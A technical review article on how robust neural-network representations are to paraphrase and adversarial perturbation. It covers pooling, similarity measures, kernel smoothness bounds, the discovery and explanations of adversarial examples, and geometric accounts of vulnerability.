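# Robustness of learned representations to rephrasing and adversarial perturbation

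## Representations and near-equivalent inputs

The robustness of a learned representation is the degree to which a trained neural network gives similar internal descriptions to inputs that ought to count as the same, and different descriptions to inputs that ought not. The internal description is a list of numbers that the network computes while turning an input (an image, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word). Engineers use these lists directly to search documents, group similar texts or score a summary against a reference. Researchers examine them for signs of what a model is computing. Both uses assume that a harmless change, such as rewording a sentence or altering an image too slightly to see, will leave the list roughly the same, and that a change that matters will alter it. Experiments can test that assumption only after someone has defined "the same" and "similar", which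 is a good part of the difficulty.

### From an input to a vector

Each layer of a network transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the vector of those activations is the input's representation at that layer. In a language model, this vector is usually called a hidden state. An input therefore has one representation per layer, and the representations of two inputs can be close at one layer and far apart at another.

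Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through all its layers. The running vector at each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as a sum:

hₗ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₗ + MLPₗ)

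Here h₀ is the vector the model first looks up for the token. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) transforms each position separately. Apart from some rescaling between layers, each layer only adds to the existing vector, so the looked-up vector for the original word is still a term in the sum at the last layer, though later terms may cancel it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the classic design, in which h₀ is itself the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for its position in the text.

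A sentence of T tokens thus has T vectors at each layer, and comparing two sentences requires combining or selecting from these to get one vector per sentence, which is called pooling. Mean pooling takes the average, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T, where the subscript now counts tokens, and last-token pooling keeps only h_T. Neither method is clearly better. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position can draw on the whole text. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this as a reason to use last-token pooling. Mean pooling also includes vectors that the model computed from the opening words alone. However, *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the last token's vector depends heavily on the text near the end, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that its quality drops sharply as texts get longer.

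Results about "the representation of a sentence" always depend partly on the pooling rule. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three open models by training simple classifiers to detect 17 properties of a passage. The best rule, which was based on windows of text, scored 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.764 for the last token. The gap was small on average but grew to between 0.04 and 0.11 on properties of moderate difficulty.

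With one vector per input, closeness becomes a matter of geometry. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, ‖u − v‖. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine ignores length, so a vector and its tenfold multiple have cosine 1 however far apart they lie. For vectors of length 1 this disagreement disappears:

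‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit vectors, then, the two measures rank every set of pairs in the same order. High cosines make vectors seem closer than they are. For example, a cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a distance of 0.1, and 0.98 to a distance of 0.2. But raw distances mean little without a scale. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images by a few pixels and compared the representations that a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) computed before and after. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the mean cosine was 0.995 and the mean raw distance was 104 for the same pairs.

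### Which inputs count as near

Two inputs are near-equivalent if they should be treated the same way for a given purpose. Experimenters need a more precise criterion, so they use three tests.

Two images usually count as near-equivalent if the distance between their pixel values is small. This distance can be the largest change to any single pixel, the number of pixels that change, or the Euclidean distance over all pixels. For text, the measure is often edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. A third test is whether the inputs have the same meaning. People can judge this, or an experimenter can create inputs that share a meaning, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

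A computer can quickly measure how similar two texts are in wording, but people usually care about whether they mean the same thing. Texts with similar wording can contradict each other, and texts with different wording can agree. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one inserted word but contradict each other. This pattern is general because the natural way to deny a statement is to keep it and add something. "The physician arrived late" and "Our doctor didn't get here on time" have no words in common but say much the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. Reversals made with a minimal edit had a mean overlap of about 0.715 with the original statement, while full, faithful restatements had a mean overlap of about 0.062.

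Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, replacing the bird with a pineapple in one version and adding random speckle to the original in the other. The two changes had exactly the same Euclidean size, but the speckled picture still plainly shows a goldfinch.

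Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels. A program could then label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example.

Text researchers who use edit distance therefore have to assume that it tracks meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, state the assumption openly. They take the map from texts to meanings to be bi-Lipschitz, which is to say that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances beyond fixed factors:

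L₁ · edits(x, x′) ≤ M(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · edits(x, x′)

M is the distance in meaning, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The motivation is that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly. The bounds are a reasonable rule of thumb for small random edits, but they fail if taken literally for all texts. A perfect paraphrase has M = 0 and a positive number of edits, which would require L₁ to be zero. Adding the word "not" can turn a claim into its denial with a single edit, so L₂ must be large enough to cover that distance, which makes the upper bound too loose to be informative about other edits.

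Whether two texts count as equivalent also depends on the use. "The results were disappointing" and "The results were a total disaster, frankly" may be equivalent for a program that sorts reports by topic, but a style classifier needs to distinguish them. A representation that changes with tone is therefore a problem for the topic sorter and useful to the style classifier. A fact checker would ignore the tone but might still object to "total". Scoring guides for human judges also leave room for interpretation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) quotes one in which 0.8 stands for texts that are "mostly equivalent, but some unimportant details differ", but which details are unimportant depends on the purpose of the comparison. Representations do carry detail that some users would want removed. Agarwal's classifiers detected academic tone and bureaucratic register with scores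 above 0.9 under every competitive pooling rule.

### Two ways to fail

Given a distance in meaning, M, chosen for a particular purpose, a network can fail in two ways. Let R(x, x′) be the distance between the representations of inputs x and x′ at some layer. Each distance has a small threshold and a large one, ε_M and δ_M for M, and ε_R and δ_R for R.

- Excessive sensitivity: there are inputs with M(x, x′) < ε_M and R(x, x′) > δ_R. The meanings nearly coincide and the representations lie far apart.
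- Excessive invariance: there are inputs with M(x, x′) > δ_M and R(x, x′) < ε_R. The meanings differ and the representations nearly coincide.

This is essentially the formulation of Li and colleagues, who leave the thresholds to the user. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues first paired the two errors in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), where they argued that image networks suffer from both at once. Their version concerns activations inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues apply the same split to the final label, which can change when it should not or stay the same when it should change.

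A representation can be too sensitive to rephrasing or not sensitive enough to changes in meaning, and a test for only one of these errors is easy to pass. For example, a network that mapped every input to the same vector would never be too sensitive, but it would be useless. Many experiments on text therefore use three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a lexical distractor, which shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) count a success when the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, so they don't need to pick distance thresholds.

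Take as anchor "The nurse thanked the doctor", as paraphrase "The doctor was thanked by the nurse", and as distractor "The doctor thanked the nurse". The simplest possible representation averages one fixed vector per word and ignores the order. The anchor and the distractor contain the same five words, so they get exactly the same vector:

(2·the + nurse + thanked + doctor) / 5

The paraphrase has two further words, "was" and "by", and a different average:

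(2·the + nurse + thanked + doctor + was + by) / 7

Suppose that the vectors of different words all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The anchor then has cosine 1 with the distractor and √7/3, about 0.88, with the paraphrase. The distractor therefore comes out identical to the anchor even though it reverses who thanked whom, while the paraphrase comes out different despite preserving it. Edit distance also wrongly ranks the distractor as closer to the anchor, since it is two word replacements away and the paraphrase is four edits away.

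*Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) points out that averaging word vectors makes "John drank wine" and "Wine drank John" equal, because addition does not depend on order. *Distributed Representations for Compositional Semantics* (2014) raises the same objection. Adding position vectors at the input does not fix this by itself. The anchor and distractor both fill positions one to five, so the position vectors contribute the same total to each average. Last-token pooling at the input also fails, because the paraphrase and the distractor both end in "nurse" while the anchor ends in "doctor". A pooled vector can reflect who did what only after attention has mixed word and position information across the sentence. Whether trained models use this information well has to be tested by experiment. *Do Large Language Models know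 who did what to whom?* (2025) uses the same three-sentence design, comparing a base sentence with a passive version that keeps the roles and an active version that swaps them.

Trained models can embed a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a widely used sentence encoder, and a long sentence saying that grant funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. This is a single example, but *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same ordering in two families of models that embed text and audio together, where a statement was at least as close to its negation as to a true paraphrase.

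However, *Similarity Gates* stresses that reversals in these tests usually share far more wording with the original than the paraphrases do, so the ordering partly reflects how experimenters chose the pairs and does not prove that the representation fails to encode the negation. A fair test also includes paraphrases that keep most of the wording and reversals that change most of it.

### Stable representations and stable answers

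A representation can change even when the output stays the same, because later layers can ignore some directions entirely. They can also be very sensitive to other directions, so a tiny change in the representation can change the output when the decision is close. If every token's vector at a layer is exactly the same for two inputs, everything the network computes from that layer onwards is also the same. Nearly identical vectors don't guarantee this, and neither do identical pooled vectors, since pooling discards information.

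In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, Wani and colleagues found that shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, even though the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed representations was 0.995. Printing text such as "Answer is X" across the image lowered the similarity to 0.918, yet the model kept its answer about four times in five. However, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that although activations shift even when a perturbation leaves the answer unchanged, they shift more on average when the answer changes.

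A network's outputs can stay the same while its hidden representations change. In a network with two linear layers, the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged for every input but can make the hidden representation look completely different. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses such changes in deep linear networks and shows that a decoder fitted to the original hidden layer soon fails as the weights move between equivalent solutions. Because the weights change rather than the input, this does not show that rewording has such effects, but it does show that stable behaviour does not imply a stable representation.

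### Average and worst cases

A perturbation is any change to an input, whether random, natural or chosen. Average-case robustness asks how a network fares on a typical perturbation from some collection, and worst-case robustness asks how it fares on the most damaging one. For a loss ℓ, which measures how bad an outcome is, and perturbations p from an allowed set, the two quantities are:

- average case: the mean over inputs x of the mean over p of ℓ(p(x))
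- worst case: the mean over inputs x of the maximum over p of ℓ(p(x))

Average-case and worst-case robustness both average over inputs and differ only in how they treat the perturbation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes this distinction for image classifiers. For representations, the change in representation, R(x, p(x)), replaces the loss. Li and colleagues search for the largest R within a fixed number of edits to expose excessive sensitivity, and for the smallest R between clearly different texts to expose excessive invariance.

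Many inputs can be vulnerable to at least one change even when most changes leave the answer the same. When Wani and colleagues tested natural changes on the small Qwen model, 7.9% of trials changed the answer, but 37.6% of images had at least one change that did so. Even the second figure covers only the changes they tried. An adversarial perturbation is a small change found by searching for a way to alter the output or the representation as much as possible. When they ran such a search, limiting each pixel to a change of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, they succeeded more than 79% of the time.

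Average-case robustness can be enough for random disturbances such as camera shake, but a content filter that people try to evade needs something closer to worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which seeks a compromise between the two standards, notes that training against worst-case perturbations tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A worst-case guarantee also depends on a well-chosen set of allowed changes. If the set includes the 20-pixel change that turns a 3 into a 5, a network that labels the 3 correctly and never changes its answer within the set will mislabel the 5.

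## Kernel similarity, the smoothness assumption and adversarial examples

An adversarial search succeeds when it finds a small change to the input that causes a large change in a network's output. Part of the existing mathematical theory of how fast a function can change comes from kernel methods, learning algorithms that compare each new input with stored training examples. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), which introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, presented them as a failure of the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods. To judge that claim, we need to know what a kernel guarantees.

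### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring their similarity, subject to one condition. There must be some way of turning each input x into a vector Φ(x) so that the kernel is the inner product of the two vectors:

k(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

The map Φ is called a feature map, and the space containing its output vectors is called a feature space. For inputs that are single numbers, the feature map Φ(x) = (x, x²) gives the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′². The inputs 2 and 3 become (2, 4) and (3, 9), and their kernel value is 6 + 36 = 42.

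The most familiar kernel for images and other vectors is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Some papers, including *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018), omit the 2 in the kernel's exponent, which amounts to choosing a different width. The kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but the algorithms don't need to compute the feature vectors because they use only their inner products. Every feature vector has length 1, since k(x, x) = 1, so the kernel value is also the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

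A kernel machine is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

Training chooses the weights α. In terms of feature vectors, f(x) = v · Φ(x), where v = α₁Φ(x₁) + … + αₙΦ(xₙ). The function is linear in Φ(x), though it can be a complicated nonlinear function of x. The length of v is the norm of the function, ‖f‖. For example, with the feature map Φ(x) = (x, x²), the function f(x) = 3x + 4x² has v = (3, 4) and norm 5.

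### How far the output can move

The norm limits how much f can differ between two inputs. Subtracting the two values gives

f(x) − f(x′) = v · (Φ(x) − Φ(x′))

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the difference is at most ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖. Multiplying out the squared length of Φ(x) − Φ(x′) turns it into kernel values, and the result is

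|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) )

The square root is the kernel distance, which is the distance between the two inputs in feature space. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls the bound a classic result that seems to be folklore.

For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and two inputs 0.1 apart, the kernel value k is exp(−0.005), or about 0.995, and √(2 − 2k) is about 0.10. A function of norm 5 can then differ by at most about 0.5 between the two inputs, and a function of norm 50 by at most about 5. If a classifier labels outputs above 0 "cat" and outputs below 0 "dog", moving from one input to the other cannot change the label of an output of 1 when the norm is 5, but may when the norm is 50. A function that outputs +1 at one of these inputs and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least about 20, so fitting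 training data with close neighbours in different classes requires a larger norm.

The choice of distance matters as much as the norm. With a width of 0.1 instead of 1, the same two inputs have a kernel value of about 0.61 and a kernel distance of about 0.89, so the function of norm 5 can now change by up to 4.4 between them. In the extreme case, a valid kernel can return 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Every pair of different inputs is then √2 apart, so the kernel can't represent some inputs as closer than others. Fiedler notes that, in general, the kernel distance does not take into account any existing distance between the inputs. A kernel computed from a network's own representations can therefore place two images far apart even though they look the same. Having a kernel does not guarantee that a function is smooth, because smoothness depends on the function's norm and on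 the distance one cares about.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the Gaussian kernel, the kernel distance is at most ‖x − x′‖/σ, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖/σ in Euclidean distance.

That guarantee is weaker for images than it sounds. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by only 0.06 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. At width 1 the kernel distance is then about 1.2, close to its maximum of √2, or about 1.4, so the bound is almost as loose for a slightly altered digit as for an unrelated picture.

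### The claim of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Deep networks are supposed to generalise far from their training examples. They can recognise an object from a new viewpoint, for instance, even though the pixels are very different.
2. People who say this take for granted that the networks also generalise nearby, so that any image within a small radius of a training image gets the right label with high probability.
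3. For pictures this would be correct behaviour, because an imperceptible change does not normally alter what a picture shows.
4. A simple search finds imperceptible changes that make deep networks misclassify images they had classified correctly.

They concluded that for deep networks "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold".

The smoothness assumption can mean that the true labels vary smoothly, which is claimed in the third step, or that the trained model's output does, which is denied in the fourth. The experiments test only the model's smoothness. The conclusion also suggests that kernel methods would have done better, but Szegedy and colleagues did not test this by attacking a Gaussian kernel machine.

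Their search looks for the smallest change r that gives image x a chosen wrong label l, while keeping every pixel in its legal range:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f returns a label and m is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, adjusting the weight until the label changed. The changes they found are therefore small, but not necessarily the smallest possible. On AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, 64 such changes had an average distortion of about 0.0065. Distortion is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, so 0.0065 is less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

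The more detailed results come from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the average distortion at which the search reduced each model's accuracy on the training images to zero. For comparison, the last column gives each model's error rate under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | Test error, clean images | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Training-image errors under noise of 0.1 |
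|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder features with a classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

Random noise almost twice as large as the adversarial changes caused no errors in the two deep networks and no additional errors in the linear models. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hard for people to read, about half of them were still classified correctly. Good average-case robustness therefore did not imply good worst-case robustness, even for the same networks and images.

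The changes also carried over from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes made to fool the first network raised the second network's error rate from 2.1% on unaltered test images to 5.9%. Enlarging the changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised it to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. A chance quirk of one training run would not transfer like this, so the weakness must have something to do with the data or with what the networks share.

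### Multiplying the stretch of each layer

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to measure instability from the weights alone. If each layer k of a network stretches distances by at most a factor Lₖ, the layers together stretch them by at most the product:

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K · ‖r‖

Here φ(x) is the output of the last layer, K. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Setting negative values to zero cannot push two vectors further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

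For AlexNet's eight weight layers, they calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The product is about 790,000, leaving out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have constants of their own. Multiplying only the bounds up to a hidden layer gives a bound on how far that layer's representation can move. For the five convolutional layers, that product is about 16,000.

These are only upper bounds, as Szegedy and colleagues stress. Small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't show that any exist. The product is a tight bound only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

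The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee for a network like AlexNet. According to *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020), a label cannot change as long as the perturbation, measured in Euclidean distance, is smaller than the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. With a gap of 10 and a constant of 790,000, the protected radius is about 0.000009. Changing a single pixel by one step out of 255 moves the image by 0.004, more than 400 times that radius.

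One could instead train the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the upper bound on each layer's constant, and later methods do this or force every layer's constant to be 1. But Rosca and colleagues show a small network that loses much of its accuracy under the strict method, because the constraint applies even in regions with no data. Penalising steep gradients only around the training data reduced accuracy far less. A small Lipschitz constant also protects only against excessive sensitivity, not excessive invariance.

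### Linear models and sums over many pixels

The table of MNIST distortions undermines the idea that depth is to blame. The search fooled the weakly penalised linear classifier at a distortion of 0.062 and the network with two hidden layers of 100 units at 0.058. The linear models that resisted larger changes had stronger weight penalties and made up to 20% errors on clean images. All of these linear models are also kernel machines, because the inner product x · x′ is a kernel whose feature map is the identity, and the norm of a function w · x is the length of w. The experiment meant to set deep networks apart from kernel methods therefore included a kernel method that was about as easy to fool as the network.

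Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built an explanation on this fact. A linear model computes a score w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most effective choice is to move each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score then changes by

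ε · m · n

The allowed change per pixel is the same for any image size, but its effect on the score adds up over all the pixels. Take ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and weights that all have size 0.01. With 784 pixels, the score moves by about 0.03. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score moves by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the photograph's score typically moves by ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The noise in the MNIST experiment did so little damage for the same reason.

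The worst-case change grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger. If the Euclidean length of w stays fixed instead, the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the worst-case change grows only with √n. High dimension makes a model easier to attack, but how much easier depends on how training affects the size of the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. If so, a single step along the gradient should fool them:

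η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

J is the loss, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the change is visible but the digits remain readable. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a deep network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on such examples lowered the deep network's error rate on them to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

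The linear view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation works if it is large enough and points broadly along the gradient, and models that learn similar weights from similar data will share such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and looked at the images that both it and a second model got wrong. A linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network in 84.6% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for a classifier built from Gaussian-shaped units.

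### Testing the linear explanation

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the premise directly. Many image networks are exactly piecewise linear, because their units either pass a value through or set it to zero. Within a region where no unit switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They applied it to the line from an image to the same image perturbed by the fast gradient sign method.

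The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear around each image. It also tended to cross more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction, by a median factor of 1.36 for an ordinarily trained network on one of the two image collections. The network could still be nearly linear if neighbouring regions had almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The mean error was above 250%. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer regions. These networks are therefore more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity made networks vulnerable.

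This refutes the claim that a network is close to linear between an image and its adversarial counterpart. The argument that many small changes add up still holds exactly for linear models and explains why they fail. The finding is also consistent with the success of the one-step attack, which works as long as the loss keeps rising along the chosen direction, even if the gradient changes greatly in other respects. The explanation is probably best read as showing that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity, and the later measurements as showing that deep networks are nevertheless substantially nonlinear.

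### Kernel machines under attack

Classifiers built on Gaussian similarity looked more promising because their output fades far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues listed such networks among the models that resist adversarial examples, although their attack still gave a shallow network of Gaussian-shaped units an error rate of 55.4%. The network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images, but this low confidence helps only if something downstream acts on it.

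Later attacks aimed at kernel machines were more successful. *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) computes small perturbations for support vector machines, a standard type of kernel classifier, with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels, and reports fooling rates of up to 100%.

The broadest comparison so far is more favourable to kernels. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel machines and small neural networks on several image collections and found that kernel accuracy usually fell more slowly as the allowed change grew. But the results varied widely with the training method. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with each pixel changed by up to 40 steps out of 255, a Gaussian kernel machine trained by logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared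 with 12.5% for one trained by ridge regression and 16.2% for one trained as a support vector machine. Two neural networks trained specifically to resist attacks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. However, the logistic machine was among the least accurate on clean images. On two-class problems from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a simple convolutional network did as well as the kernel machines under one type of attack and better under another.

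All three of those Gaussian machines satisfy the norm bound, so satisfying it can't be what made one of them robust. Yadav and colleagues also found that narrower kernels gave more robust classifiers, though for a fixed norm the bound gets looser as the width shrinks. The norm after training also changes with the width, and the bound doesn't determine which effect is larger. When they let a kernel machine learn which input directions to emphasise, accuracy on clean images often improved, but further rounds of this feature learning reduced robustness.

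Part of the reason is that the bound is loose. If an adversary could move the feature vector Φ(x) by any vector of length δ, the worst change in output would be exactly δ · ‖f‖, but real inputs reach only some of those positions, so their worst change can be smaller. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) describes a way to train kernel models against an adversary that can move Φ(x) freely within this distance. Such an adversary can cover every permitted change to the input, and its worst case has a closed form.

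### Networks that are kernel machines

Some neural networks are themselves kernel machines, at least in an idealised limit. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights w:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel's feature map sends an input to the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights. This kernel normally changes during training, but it stays fixed for an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a very small learning rate. In that case, training the network by gradient descent on squared error gives the same result as regression with this kernel.

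Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the equivalence between wide networks and kernel methods to compute adversarial perturbations from the kernel and training data alone, without the networks' trained weights. They applied these perturbations to wide two-layer networks trained to tell cars from aeroplanes. Accuracy eventually fell to 0%, as it did under attacks computed from the networks themselves. In this regime, the kernel method and the network compute almost the same function and the same perturbations defeat both, so the kernel method's smoothness does not make it more robust than the network.

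The kernel also offers a way to see where the brittleness sits. The table of kernel values between all training inputs has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the trained function splits into one part for each. Tsilivis and Kempe tested each part as a classifier in its own right. Parts with large eigenvalues tended to withstand perturbation, while many with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label correctly on clean images and failed under attack. The norm bound suggests why. If Y is the list of training labels, the squared norm of a function that fits them exactly is

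‖f‖² = (v₁ · Y)²/λ₁ + (v₂ · Y)²/λ₂ + …

A part with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm for each unit of label it fits. Gradient descent fits the parts with large eigenvalues first, so a network learns its more robust features early and then gains accuracy from fragile ones. When Tsilivis and Kempe discarded the fragile parts afterwards, they could not get a classifier that was both robust and usefully accurate. In ordinary finite networks, training on adversarial examples changed the kernel and shifted its weight towards the largest eigenvalues.

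### Current networks and geometric explanations

Ordinary training still produces networks with no worst-case robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0% when an attack can change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Wani and colleagues' search against the small Qwen model showed that multimodal training has not removed the problem either, though a single 2-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the largest systems.

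Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric cause. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and ask how many dimensions this set has. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. They then measure how evenly the samples vary in different directions with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

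The λs are the variances along the principal axes of the samples. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for images that the network confidently assigned to that class. They argue that a set that fills nearly all of image space will pass close to every image, so a small step is enough to reach the wrong class.

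They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The sets of images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" had a ratio above 135,000, out of a maximum of 150,528, and the sets that matched a caption of random letters had indistinguishable values. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust network's sets had a far higher dimension than real photographs do.

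The comparison is less direct than it looks. The samples start as random noise, which already varies almost evenly in every direction, and the procedure stops as soon as the network is confident, so much of their dimension probably comes from the noise. A robust network requires larger adjustments before it becomes confident, which would lower the ratio, so some of the correlation could result from how the measure works. People also ignore faint noise, so they accept slight changes to a cat photograph in every direction, and the set of images they would call a cat is larger than any collection of photographs. Still, these networks, including CLIP, confidently match images to a class or caption when a person would see only noise.

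Salvatore and colleagues support the link from dimension to distance with a simplified model in which the set is a random ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps moves it only about 1.7. The model therefore gets the direction of the effect right but doesn't explain why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

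Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) give a different geometric account, based on hidden representations, in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained networks one layer at a time, pushing the ratio of between-class to within-class distance at each layer towards a chosen value slightly above 1. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, networks with three hidden layers reached accuracies similar to those from ordinary training and lost accuracy more slowly under attack. Deeper layers were more robust than shallow ones. Because the training method acts directly on the arrangement of representations, these results are experimental evidence that this arrangement affects robustness.

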